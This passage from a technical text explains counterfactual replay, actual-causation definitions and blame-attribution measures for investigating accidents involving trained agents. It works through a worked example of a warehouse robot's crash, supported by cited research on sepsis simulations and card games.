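| Event | Penalty | Expected number if it keeps speed | Expected number if it brakes |
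|---|---|---|---|
| braking at far | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| braking later | 2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| crash | 10 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Total expected penalty | | 4 | 5.3 |

The robot kept its speed because braking early carried a penalty of 4 and would have saved only 0.9 in expected crash penalties and 1.8 in later braking penalties. If the map had shown no crashes after keeping speed, the robot would have learned that late braking always works, and the inquiry would examine the training simulator instead.

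Yau and colleagues found a fault of this sort in a blackjack agent trained on a small, fixed set of past games. The agent stopped drawing cards too early, and its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going over 21.

The main drawback for an inquiry is that the map must be built during training. The map does not affect what the agent learns, so a manufacturer that had kept its training data and random seeds could in principle repeat the training with the map added. With deep networks, however, the map no longer matches the Q-values exactly, and Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to assign accountability wrongly. An investigator with the policy and an environment model can always simulate what happens next, but this shows where the robot goes, not what its training led it to expect.

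### Changing the environment until the agent acts as expected

Sometimes an agent's action is puzzling because of what the observer assumed. In Finkelstein and colleagues' taxi example, the observer did not know that the taxi needed fuel. In their method, the observer lists the actions they expect in some states, and a program changes the environment model until a retrained agent takes those actions.

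A suitable change can make almost any behaviour match any expectation, so Finkelstein and colleagues consider only changes that the observer would understand and look for the smallest set of them. The program can remove conditions such as the need for fuel, merge states by ignoring a variable, ignore some effects of an action, or make an uncertain action always have its most likely result.

With the penalties above, the warehouse robot would keep its speed after retraining even if early braking always worked, because the expected penalty for braking early would only fall from 5.3 to 5, compared with 4 for keeping speed. So the chance that braking fails, which an investigator might suspect first, doesn't explain the robot's choice. Removing the penalty for braking at far would make the robot brake, since the expected penalty for braking early would fall to 1.3. Raising the crash penalty from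 10 to 100 would also make it brake, with an expected penalty of 8 for braking early and 22 for keeping speed. "The braking penalty was too high" and "the crash penalty was too low" are therefore both correct explanations, and which one the program reported would depend on how it measures the smallest change. People investigating the choice of rewards would want both.

Finkelstein and colleagues tested the idea on 12 environments, including some with several agents, using observers who lacked some of the facts. Each candidate change requires retraining an agent, so they limited the search to three changes at a time. The most thorough search matched the expected behaviour best, but on one task it took more than seven times as long as a faster version. The faster version reused what the agent had already learned and tested related changes as a group, dropping the group if it had no effect.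 It achieved an 84 per cent match on its worst single-agent task, and its match was at most 10 per cent lower than the thorough search's on tasks with several agents.

The method needs the training algorithm and a simulator, so the investigator usually needs the manufacturer's help. It also explains the behaviour of newly trained agents. If two training runs in the unchanged environment produce different policies, a change in behaviour may be due to chance, so the investigator should repeat training in that environment as a control.

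The choice of method depends on what the person asking needs to know. An engineer who suspects a faulty sensor needs an abductive or contrastive explanation, which shows whether a different reading from that sensor could have changed the action. A safety regulator who asks whether the robot should have braked at "far" needs to know the risk of each action. The warehouse staff, who expected the robot to slow down for people, need to know what change to its environment or training would have made it do so.

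## Finding which actions caused a failure

If the warehouse robot brakes at far and then follows its trained policy, it crashes with probability 0.11, compared with 0.2 if it keeps its speed. Both figures are averages over all the runs that could follow. Investigators of a single accident need to know whether this robot would still have hit this worker if it had braked at far. The crash is evidence about this because late braking fails only one time in five. Something was therefore probably unusual about the occasion, such as a worker who was slow to step aside, and it might have caused a crash at low speed too. The MDP cannot represent that information.

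### Replaying a run with one change

A structural causal model makes room for it. The modeller writes the next state as a function of the present state, the action and a noise term, which stands for everything that the state leaves out:

next state = f(state, action, noise)

Once the noise has a value, the function gives a single next state. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) replay a run in three steps that the computer scientist Judea Pearl called abduction, action and prediction. They infer which noise values could have produced the recorded run, change the action, and recompute the run with those values.

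The warehouse model needs two noise terms, floor noise and crash noise, each a random number between 0 and 1. If the robot brakes in the far state, it skids when the floor noise is below 0.1. Near the worker, it crashes when the crash noise is below a threshold that depends on its state and action.

| State and action | Crash if the crash noise is below |
|---|---|
| near-fast, keep | 0.5 |
| near-fast, brake | 0.2 |
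| near-slow, keep | 0.1 |
| near-slow, brake | 0 (never) |

These equations reproduce the MDP's probabilities exactly. The robot crashed after braking late, so the crash noise was below 0.2, and every value in that range is equally likely. The log contains no information about the floor noise, because the robot did not brake at far.

The investigator now changes the action at far to "brake" and lets the policy choose the rest. With probability 0.1 the robot skids, reaches near-fast and brakes. It is then in the same position as in the log, with the same noise, so it crashes again. With probability 0.9 it reaches near-slow, keeps its speed and crashes if the noise is below 0.1, which is half of the possible range. The chance that the crash would have happened anyway is therefore

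0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

*ReplayRCA* (2026) describes tests in a deterministic software environment, which has no noise to infer. A program restores the exact state before a recorded step, substitutes another action and lets the agent continue. It also replays the original action from the same point as a control, because the agent's own later choices can vary.

At the other extreme, some environments are too complex for their states to be listed. For these, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a model to predict how an observed run would have changed under another action if the environment's randomness had stayed the same. They argue that this can be easier than predicting a whole new run. They use the predictions in training to separate an action's effect from luck, which an accident investigator also needs to do.

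### Three causal models of one crash

The calculation above used the same crash noise for both near states, and low values led to a crash in both. The MDP doesn't require this assumption, and whether it is right depends on why robots hit people in this aisle.

Suppose a crash depends on how quickly the worker steps aside. A fast robot hits any worker who is fairly slow, while a slow robot hits only the very slowest. One noise term then affects both states in the same direction, and the answer is 0.55.

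Suppose instead that fast robots crash because their wheels slip under hard braking, and slow robots crash because the worker is looking the other way. These causes are independent, so the crash probability at near-slow is still 0.1 even though late braking failed. The answer is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

Or suppose the worker crosses the aisle at a random moment. A fast robot arrives early and hits people who cross early, while a slow one hits people who cross late. A worker whom the fast robot hit would have left the aisle before the slow one arrived. With the slow robot, only the skid could then have led to a crash, so the answer is 0.10.

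| How the noise works | Chance of a crash with early braking, after this crash | The same, after a run that ended clear | Average over all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.55 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Independent | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Opposite directions | 0.10 | 0.1125 | 0.11 |

The last column weights crashes by 0.2 and clear runs by 0.8. All three models give 0.11, which is the MDP's figure for early braking. Even a million trials with a dummy would not show which model is right, because each trial shows the result of only one action, never of both on the same occasion. Oberst and Sontag conclude more generally that data cannot distinguish between such models, even when the MDP is fully known.

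Camera footage of the worker walking across the aisle would give the investigator a reason to prefer the model with opposite directions. Adding the worker's position and speed to the state would be better still, because less of the outcome would then depend on noise.

### Assumptions that give a single answer

Without such evidence, researchers usually add an assumption. The standard one for two outcomes is monotonicity, which means that an action that lowers the overall chance of a crash never turns a safe run into a crash. In the warehouse example, this gives a value of 0.55.

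Oberst and Sontag extended the idea to any number of outcomes with a condition called counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome i happened, its probability was pᵢ, and another action would have made it pᵢ′. Then outcome j could have happened instead only if

pⱼ′ / pⱼ > pᵢ′ / pᵢ

This is reasonable at near-fast. Keeping speed instead of braking would have raised the crash probability from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowered the probability of "clear" from 0.8 to 0.5. The robot crashed while braking, so under counterfactual stability it would also have crashed without braking. If the noise for the two actions were independent, the robot would have had a 0.5 chance of missing the worker by not braking.

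The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It draws a random number gⱼ for each possible outcome from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the outcome that happens is the one with the largest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ

To replay a run with a different action, an investigator can draw many sets of these numbers, keep only the sets that reproduce the recorded outcome, and recompute the result with the other action's probabilities. The method works with any model that has discrete states, which partly explains its popularity. With only two outcomes, it is equivalent to a single noise term that works in the same direction everywhere, so it gives 0.55 for the robot.

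*Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) introduces another condition, noise monotonicity. The modeller ranks the outcomes, and a higher noise value must never produce a lower-ranked outcome. Every MDP fits some model that meets this condition. Unlike counterfactual stability alone, the condition yields a single answer. If "crash" ranks below "clear", the answer for the warehouse is again 0.55.

With more than two outcomes, the way we rank them can change the counterfactual answer. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, outcomes 1 to 4 have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. Outcome 2 happened. The alternative would have led to outcome 3 if the ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if it is 1, 2, 4, 3. Outcome 3 is a strange result because the alternative makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged,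 and counterfactual stability rules it out. If the warehouse model also included "hits a shelf", the modeller would have to decide where to rank it.

Noise monotonicity also rules out the worker who crosses at a random moment. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) describes a broader family of models in which the direction of the noise's effect may reverse with the context and the counterfactual answer is still unique. In the warehouse, though, the data would not show whether the direction reversed, so the modeller would have to supply that information.

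Any error in the MDP also carries over into the replay. Oberst and Sontag demonstrated this with a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They learned a treatment policy from the records of 1,000 simulated patients after hiding each patient's glucose level and diabetes status. The new policy was worse than the one that had produced the records, but it scored higher on the usual estimates.

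The researchers then replayed each patient's case under the new policy. About 10 per cent of the patients had died in reality but went home in most of their replays. In one of these replays, the policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The replay was wrong, but because it described a specific patient, a doctor could check it against the chart.

### Reporting a range

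An investigator can also avoid choosing a causal model and calculate the lowest and highest answers that any model consistent with the MDP could give. The difficulty is the number of models. Each value of the noise amounts to a complete table of the next state for every state and action. The warehouse has five states, counting "crash" and "clear", and two actions, so there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, such tables. Earlier methods searched over the probabilities of all of them. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that for an MDP the search reduces to short formulas. If the recorded outcome had probability p, and the outcome of interest has probability q under the alternative, then without further assumptions

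max(0, (p + q − 1) / p) ≤ counterfactual probability ≤ min(1, q / p)

For near-slow, p is 0.2 and q is 0.1, so the crash probability lies between 0 and 0.5. Adding the skid gives a crash probability between 0.10 and 0.55 for the whole run. The lower end is for noise in opposite directions, and the upper end is for noise in the same direction.

Such ranges can be too wide to use. For example, the formula gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability that the robot at near-fast would have crashed if it had kept its speed. Lally and colleagues therefore add counterfactual stability and a condition of their own, counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, an outcome that happened cannot be less likely in the replay than in the MDP, and a possible outcome that did not happen cannot be more likely.

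They proposed it because of an oddity in the Gumbel-max model. In one small example, a state that the system did not reach had a probability of 0.6 in the MDP but 0.65 in the replay.

In the warehouse example, the two conditions narrow the range to 0.19–0.55 and imply that keeping speed at near-fast would certainly also have ended in a crash. They also rule out the case where the worker crosses at a random moment, which gives 0.10. Lally and colleagues recommend dropping the conditions where an expert judges that they do not hold.

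They apply stability only to the outcome in the log, so the range does not shrink to 0.55. If they also applied it to clear runs, a slow robot would have missed anyone whom a fast robot missed. Every crash at near-slow would then have to come from noise that also causes a crash at near-fast, which is what the same-direction model assumes.

An investigator learns less from the ranges when the environment is more random, because the ranges are wider. Their average width was 0.08 in a fairly predictable grid world and 0.55 in a more random version. Calculating the ranges was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model. In the more random grid world, the Gumbel-max model estimated a policy's average return well, as any model that fits the MDP should. But Lally and colleagues also used each method to choose better actions for individual runs. When they assumed the least favourable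 causal model, the average result was −230 for Gumbel-max and −81 for their own method.

These ranges depend on the MDP's probabilities being exact. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) allows each probability to lie in an interval estimated from data. If the intervals contain all the MDP's true probabilities with 90 per cent confidence, the resulting ranges hold with the same confidence.

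Suppose, as before, that late braking fails between 10 and 30 per cent of the time and early braking between 5 and 20 per cent. Without assumptions about the noise, the chance that the robot would have crashed anyway is anywhere from 0.05 to 1. It could be 1 because late braking might fail only 10 per cent of the time, as often as the robot crashes at near-slow, and on exactly the same occasions.

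More data removes only part of this uncertainty. In the more predictable grid world, where a policy's true average return was 333, the average range narrowed from 183 to 398 with 10,000 simulated runs to 241 to 389 with a million. It was still 249 to 387 with the exact probabilities.

### Finding the fewest changes that would have prevented the crash

Lally and colleagues use these ranges to search for the fewest changes to the recorded actions that would have given a good enough expected result, even under the least favourable causal model. Their program works backwards through the run, as in value iteration, and tracks how many changes remain.

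In the warehouse, changing one action makes a large difference. The investigator changes the action at far to "brake" and keeps the second action from the log, which was already "brake". Braking at near-slow never leads to a crash, so the robot crashes only if it skids, and the probability of a crash is 0.10. All three causal models give this figure. Even with the intervals for the braking failures, it ranges only from 0.05 to 0.2.

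But the trained robot would not have braked at near-slow. Asking what would have happened if it had braked at far and then acted as trained, rather than braked at both points, measures how much a single correction to this robot would have achieved. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) defines the total counterfactual effect as the change in outcome when everyone responds as they normally would, and the state-specific effect as the change when later actions stay as recorded. With noise in the same direction, braking at far lowers the crash probability from 1 to 0.55 if everyone responds normally, and to 0.10 if later actions stay as recorded.

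In one simulated sepsis case, a clinician followed an AI assistant's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden the recommendation, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of succeeding. Of the effect of overriding it, 45.6 per cent is attributed to what the clinician and the assistant would have done afterwards, and the rest to the change in the patient's condition.

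The number of changes needed also depends on the foil. In one run that Lally and colleagues studied, an agent in a grid world walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept the agent out of the fire on most replays, but it would never have reached its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal on more than 60 per cent of replays. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated how many changes were necessary, so an investigator who relied on it might conclude that correcting one decision would have prevented an accident when two corrections were needed.

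Sometimes no change would have helped. Under the same-direction model, the warehouse crash falls into one of three cases.

| Floor noise | Crash noise | Probability, given this crash | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.45 | braking at far |
| 0.1 or more | below 0.1 | 0.45 | braking at far and at near-slow |
| below 0.1 | below 0.2 | 0.10 | no choice of actions |

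*WhatIf* (2026) presents a method, for robots that handle objects, of separating failures caused by the choice of action from unavoidable ones. It infers the physical conditions of a failed run, finds the best plan in hindsight and calculates the regret, which is that plan's expected improvement over what the robot did. A regret of zero means no action could have avoided the failure. In the warehouse example, if a crash counts as a loss of 1, the regret is 0.9, because there is a 0.1 chance that the crash was unavoidable.

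The same method is also used to plan the robot's next attempt. For planning, it keeps the conditions that last through an episode but draws new values for momentary disturbances. To investigate a past crash, it has to keep the original disturbances as well.

### But-for causes

The usual test of causation, in law and elsewhere, is whether the outcome would have happened but for the action. Suppose the noise value in the crash was 0.15 and braking at far would have slowed the robot. The robot would then have reached near-slow, where it keeps its speed and crashes only if the noise is below 0.1. It would have passed safely, so keeping speed at far is a but-for cause of the crash.

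Now suppose the crash noise was 0.05. Braking at far would no longer have prevented the crash, since the robot would also have hit the worker at near-slow. The formal version of the test identifies a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. Here the set contains both of the robot's actions, because the investigator also has to override the second one to make the robot brake at near-slow. The cause is therefore "kept its speed at far and braked at near-fast", which is absurd because braking at near-fast was the best action available.

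The but-for test also fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the standard example. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, so her throw is not a but-for cause.

Halpern's definition, which revises two earlier ones that he wrote with Pearl, handles this by keeping some facts as they were. The event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a particular run if

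1. both X = x and the outcome happened;
2. for some set W of other variables, the outcome would not have happened if X had taken a different value while W kept its actual values;
3. no smaller part of X meets these conditions.

In the actual run, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause. For the robot with crash noise 0.05, the investigator holds its second action (W) at its actual value, "brake". If the robot then brakes at far, it reaches near-slow, brakes again, and nobody is hurt. Keeping speed at far is therefore a cause by itself, and braking late is not.

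Halpern's definition gives a stranger answer when a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee and a poisoner adds poison only because he sees this, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If W is the poisoning, so that the poison is held fixed, removing the antidote kills the victim. The definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it.

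Halpern replies that some imagined worlds are too abnormal to count. A world in which the poisoner adds poison when there is no antidote contradicts his known habits, and once the investigator excludes it, the antidote is no longer a cause. The investigator must therefore judge what is normal, and for a trained agent that judgement would have to come from its policy.

The choice of variables also affects what counts as a cause. If either lightning or a dropped match is enough to start a forest fire and both occur, the two together are a cause but neither is a cause by itself. If the modeller adds variables for whether the fire began from one source or both, the lightning and the match each become a cause. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition of causation is the right one.

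### Taking account of why an agent acted

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that these definitions don't sufficiently account for the conditions under which agents choose their actions. They study several agents that each see only part of the situation. Each agent acts on its information state, which is what it knows and uses to decide.

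In their version of the poisoning story, the bodyguard can put the antidote in the victim's water or wine. The poisoner watches and always puts the poison in the other drink. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the poisoner puts the poison in the wine, and the victim dies. Under Halpern's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim if the poison had stayed there. But the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome, because the poisoner would have switched drinks. Excluding abnormal worlds does not solve the problem, because then not even the poisoning would be a cause. The victim survives only in worlds where both substances are in the same drink, and the poisoner's habits make all of those worlds abnormal.

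Triantafyllou and colleagues add two conditions. Counterfactual eligibility allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent's information state at that moment would have been the same in the imagined run. Actual cause-witness minimality extends Halpern's third condition to W, so that no smaller set of actions drawn from the cause and W together may qualify as a cause.

Their definition starts from a but-for cause and sorts its actions into two groups. If the agent's information state is the same in the real and imagined runs, its action belongs to the cause. Otherwise, the action belongs to the contingency, the further changes that the imagined run needs. With crash noise 0.05, the robot is at far in both runs, so keeping speed there is the cause. Its second decision came at near-fast in the real run and would have come at near-slow in the imagined one, so braking there is a contingency.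 In the story of the two drinks, changing the poisoner's action alone would have saved the victim, so the poisoning is a cause and the bodyguard's choice fails the minimality condition.

The new definition does not solve every case. In Halpern's coffee story, the smallest set of actions that changes the outcome contains both the antidote and the poisoning. The bodyguard has the same information state in both runs but the poisoner does not, so the antidote is still a cause of survival. This case still requires judgements of normality, which Triantafyllou and colleagues say their definition can include.

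They used the card game Goofspiel to measure how often the older definitions break the new conditions. Each player holds cards numbered from 1 to N and bids one per round for a prize card. The side with the most points after N rounds wins. In their version, two agents that follow fixed rules play as a team against two opponents who choose partly at random. The researchers ran 50 games for each N from 4 to 8 and looked for the causes of the agents' failure to win.

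With six cards each, the agents take 12 actions in a game. In at least half of these games:

| | But-for definition | Halpern's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that break counterfactual eligibility | 3 or more | 2 or more |
| Causes that break the minimality condition | none, by definition | 4 or more |

Most of these games had at least 13 causes under Halpern's definition. Requiring the smallest possible W for each cause reduced the violations of minimality but did not remove them. The definitions therefore often disagree in ordinary play, not only in invented stories. These results do not establish which definition is right, because the researchers devised the conditions themselves and nobody compared the results with people's judgements.

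Even the new definition can identify many causes for a single failure. In one drawn game with five cards each, Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 combinations of a cause, a contingency and alternative actions, covering nine different causes. They had already limited the search to combinations of at most four actions. Their program tries every alternative, which is impractical for long runs. Halpern proved that deciding whether even a single event is a cause is NP-complete.

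They also assume that the investigator knows the policies and the exact value of the noise. After a real crash the noise is unknown, so the investigator can give only the probability that an action was a cause.

| How the noise works in the two near states | Braking at far, by itself, would have prevented the crash | Keeping speed at far was an actual cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.45 | 0.90 |
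| Independent | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Opposite directions | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The right-hand column uses the definition of Triantafyllou and colleagues and assumes that keeping speed at near-fast would also have ended in a crash. The middle column depends heavily on a causal model that investigators cannot confirm from the logs, while the right-hand column depends only on how often early braking fails. Investigators could therefore be fairly confident that the decision at far was a cause of the crash, but unsure whether correcting that decision alone would have saved the worker.

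## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Keeping speed at far was probably a cause of the warehouse crash, but other decisions also led to it. A second robot was blocking the wider aisle, and the supervisor, a program that assigns routes to the robots, had sent it there. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how much each decision contributed.

### How critical an action was

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a degree of responsibility of

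1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes after which the outcome would depend on this cause alone. An action that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. No single voter could have changed the result. If five other voters had voted the other way, the score would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 win, k is 0 and all six winning voters have a degree of 1, so the degrees are not shares of a total.

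In nine out of ten warehouse crashes like the recorded one, braking at far would have prevented the crash as long as the robot's second action stayed "brake", as in the log. No other change is needed, so keeping speed at far has a degree of responsibility of 1 in those cases. In the tenth, the robot would have skidded and crashed anyway, so the degree is 0.

Blame, as Chockler and Halpern define it, also depends on what the agent knew. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, given the situations it thought possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If none of them knows who has the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

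If the robot knows that a worker is in the aisle, its blame for keeping its speed is the chance of a crash (0.2) times the chance that this decision causes it (0.9), which is 0.18. If its camera shows an empty aisle and the chance of a hidden worker is 1 per cent, the blame is about 0.002.

Whoever assigns blame must also decide whose knowledge to judge it by. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. He bears no blame for the patient's death given what he knew, but a great deal given what the medical literature would have told him. For the robot, the equivalent standard might be what a working camera would have shown. Neither measure takes intentions into account.

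### Agents that act more than once

One agent may contribute several actions to a failure. In their 2022 work on actual causes, Triantafyllou and colleagues start from a version of the degree of responsibility that applies to agents. For each cause, this version divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency (the further changes needed). The agent's degree is the highest of these fractions.

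This version can lower an agent's degree of responsibility because its policy has a second fault. Suppose the same crash noise affects both near states. If the noise was 0.15, braking at far would have been enough to prevent the crash, and the robot's degree is 1. If the noise was 0.05, the robot would also have had to brake at near-slow. Its second action then belongs to the contingency, and its degree falls to 1/2.

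Triantafyllou and colleagues correct this by leaving the agent's own actions out of the contingency count, which gives a degree of 1 in both cases. They also average over all the causes, because an agent who could have prevented a failure in many ways had more power over it. The investigator chooses the weights. One method counts each cause once, while others also count every alternative action or contingency, or give more weight to larger improvements. In the drawn card game with 19 combinations, the larger share of responsibility moved from one agent to the other as the method used more of this information.

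Agents' degrees of responsibility also depend on how a cause is defined. Triantafyllou and colleagues took the causes that the but-for test and Halpern's definition found in 250 games, corrected those that broke their own conditions, and recalculated the degrees. The largest total change in the two agents' degrees was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method of attribution, though typical changes may be much smaller. Under the Chockler–Halpern measure, removing the causes that broke the minimality condition changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games.

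### The cost of finding the causes

*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) describes a faster way to find causes than trying every combination of actions. The program builds each combination one change at a time, choosing a round, an agent and a different card for that agent to play, and after each change it either stops or adds another. When a combination changes the result, the program discards every larger combination that contains it, because causes must be minimal. It concentrates on branches of the search that have already produced high degrees of responsibility or brought the losing team closer to winning.

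In the card game Euchre with ten cards per player, the search found the exact degrees of responsibility within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search can take more than 10 billion.

When the noise behind a run is unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic draw ten sets of noise values that fit the recorded game, compute the agents' degrees of responsibility for each set, and average them. In more than three-quarters of the runs, the error was at most 0.25 for both agents. More computing would not remove the error, because the recorded game contains too little information about the noise.

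The same averaging gives the warehouse robot 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.675 under the older measure for agents and 0.9 under the corrected one, if the noise works in the same direction at both near states. An error of 0.25 is larger than the difference of 0.225 between them.

### Shares that add up

To divide damages, a court needs shares of one total, which the Shapley value provides and degrees of responsibility do not. Suppose that braking at far would have cut the probability of this crash by 0.45, from 1 to 0.55, and that the supervisor could have kept the wider aisle free, which alone would have cut it by 0.6. Both changes together would have cut it by 0.9. The supervisor's figures are invented.

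| Order in which the parties change | Robot adds | Supervisor adds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, then supervisor | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Supervisor, then robot | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.375 | 0.525 |

The shares add up to 0.9. The remaining 0.1 belongs to neither party, because neither could have removed it.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare ways of dividing blame for poor average performance. The loss is the gap between the return of the best joint policy and the return the agents get. A group's gain is how much the return would improve if its members switched to their best policies and the other agents kept theirs. The same calculation applies to a single crash, so the warehouse figures can illustrate how the methods differ.

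Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame equal to the gain from changing that agent's behaviour alone. Average participation splits the gain from changing each group of agents equally among the members who make a difference to it, then averages these shares over all groups.

| Method | Robot | Supervisor | Total, out of 0.9 | Can a better policy raise an agent's blame? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
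| Marginal contribution | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.05 | no |
| Shapley value | 0.375 | 0.525 | 0.9 | yes |
| Average participation | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | not while the same agents make a difference |

Marginal contribution assigns more total blame here than there is loss. It can also assign none. In one test, at least two of four agents had to move to the lower level of a graph, and none did. No agent could have fixed this alone, so each received zero. The Banzhaf index, which resembles the Shapley value but gives every group equal weight, assigned the four agents more total blame than the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues also tried a method that never assigns a group more blame than its gain and otherwise assigns as much as possible. For the warehouse, it allows any split from 0.45 each to 0.3 for the robot and 0.6 for the supervisor.

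The last column of the table matters if blame is meant to encourage good behaviour. Suppose the supervisor adopts a new policy that makes this crash 0.05 less likely with the present robot but works badly with a robot that brakes early. The gain from changing only the supervisor falls to 0.55, from changing only the robot to 0.2, and from changing both to 0.85. The supervisor's Shapley share rises from 0.525 to (0.55 + (0.85 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.6, even though its new policy makes the crash less likely.

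In a simulation by Triantafyllou and colleagues, one agent steered and another could override it but incurred a penalty for doing so. Under the Shapley value, the overseer's blame was not lowest when its model of its partner was accurate. The researchers proved that no method can divide the whole loss, treat equal contributors equally, assign no blame to agents who make no difference, and guarantee that a better policy never raises an agent's blame. An inquiry awarding compensation would probably give up the guarantee about better policies, and a regulator trying to improve supervision might give up dividing the whole loss.

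The agents' policies may also be uncertain. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty should never increase an agent's blame. They call this principle Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Their program calculates the lowest blame that any plausible policy would give each agent. In their tests, this method never over-blamed an agent, whereas using the best estimate of the policies typically did. But it assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its robot's blame by withholding logs, unless the inquiry treated the refusal as evidence against the manufacturer.

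### Who could have prevented the failure

In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) look at what each group of agents could have prevented and what it knew at the time. They model the situation as a tree of moves by the agents and by chance, in which an agent may be unable to tell some positions apart. They then use the Shapley value to turn the responsibility of groups into individual shares.

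In one example, a prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires a gun that is already loaded. Guard 2 does not know whether guard 1 loaded the gun, but guard 3 sees everything. Guard 1 loads, guard 2 does nothing and guard 3 shoots.

| Form of responsibility | Who is responsible | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | a group that could have guaranteed survival from the start | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
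| Strategic backward | a group that, at some point in this run, knew enough to guarantee survival | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if guard 3 would have shot anyway | a group whose different actions would have saved the prisoner, given the others' strategies | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Causal backward, if guard 3 shot only because guard 1 had loaded | the same | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows differ only in what guard 3 would have done in a situation that never arose. An investigator can often find this out for a trained agent by querying its policy.

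Letting the other players respond also means that, in the story of the antidote in the coffee, the bodyguard has no causal responsibility for the victim's survival, without any need to judge which worlds are normal. In the story of the two rock-throwers, Halpern names only Suzy, whereas Baier and colleagues hold Suzy and Billy equally responsible. They argue that if two assassins fire at the same moment, the law would not excuse the one whose bullet arrived second.

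A program can check in polynomial time whether a given group is responsible, but calculating each agent's share is harder because the number of groups doubles with each added agent.

The definitions suit robots poorly because they depend on what an agent can guarantee. Even the best policy from far leaves a crash probability of 0.02, so the robot could never have guaranteed the worker's safety. Its forward and strategic responsibility are therefore both zero, although it made a crash ten times as likely as necessary. To be useful here, the definitions would need to require a limit on acceptable risk instead of certainty.

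### Effects that pass through other agents

When one agent acts differently, part of the effect comes from how the other agents respond. Triantafyllou and colleagues decompose counterfactual effects to separate this part from the part that passes through the environment. In their sepsis example, the two parts add up to the 82 per cent chance that overriding the AI assistant would have prevented the treatment from failing.

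The part that passes through agents is measured by leaving the patient's condition as if nobody had overridden the advice, while letting the clinician and the AI act as they would have after the override. The change in their actions alone raises the probability of success by 0.374. The other 0.446 is the probability of success the patient would lose if the override changed everyone's later decisions but not the patient's condition.

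The Shapley value then divides the 0.374 between the clinician's later decisions and the AI's. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician should foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. If the AI's share is excluded, the clinician would bear 73.5 per cent of the blame for the decision.

In the warehouse, the same decomposition counts the robot's second fault, failing to brake at near-slow, as part of the environment's effect. With noise in the same direction, braking at far cuts the crash probability by 0.45. To isolate the agent's part, the investigator leaves the robot at near-fast and gives it the second action it would have taken after braking early, which is usually "keep". The robot still crashes, so the agent's part is zero and the whole 0.45 passes through the environment. If the robot had also braked at near-slow,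 the cut would have been 0.9. An inquiry should therefore also calculate the effect with later actions held as recorded.

The measure can also understate a careless overseer's responsibility. In the sepsis simulations, the clinician's share shrank as the clinician overrode the AI less often, and it reached zero when the clinician never did. A hospital might well regard that failure to check as the main fault.

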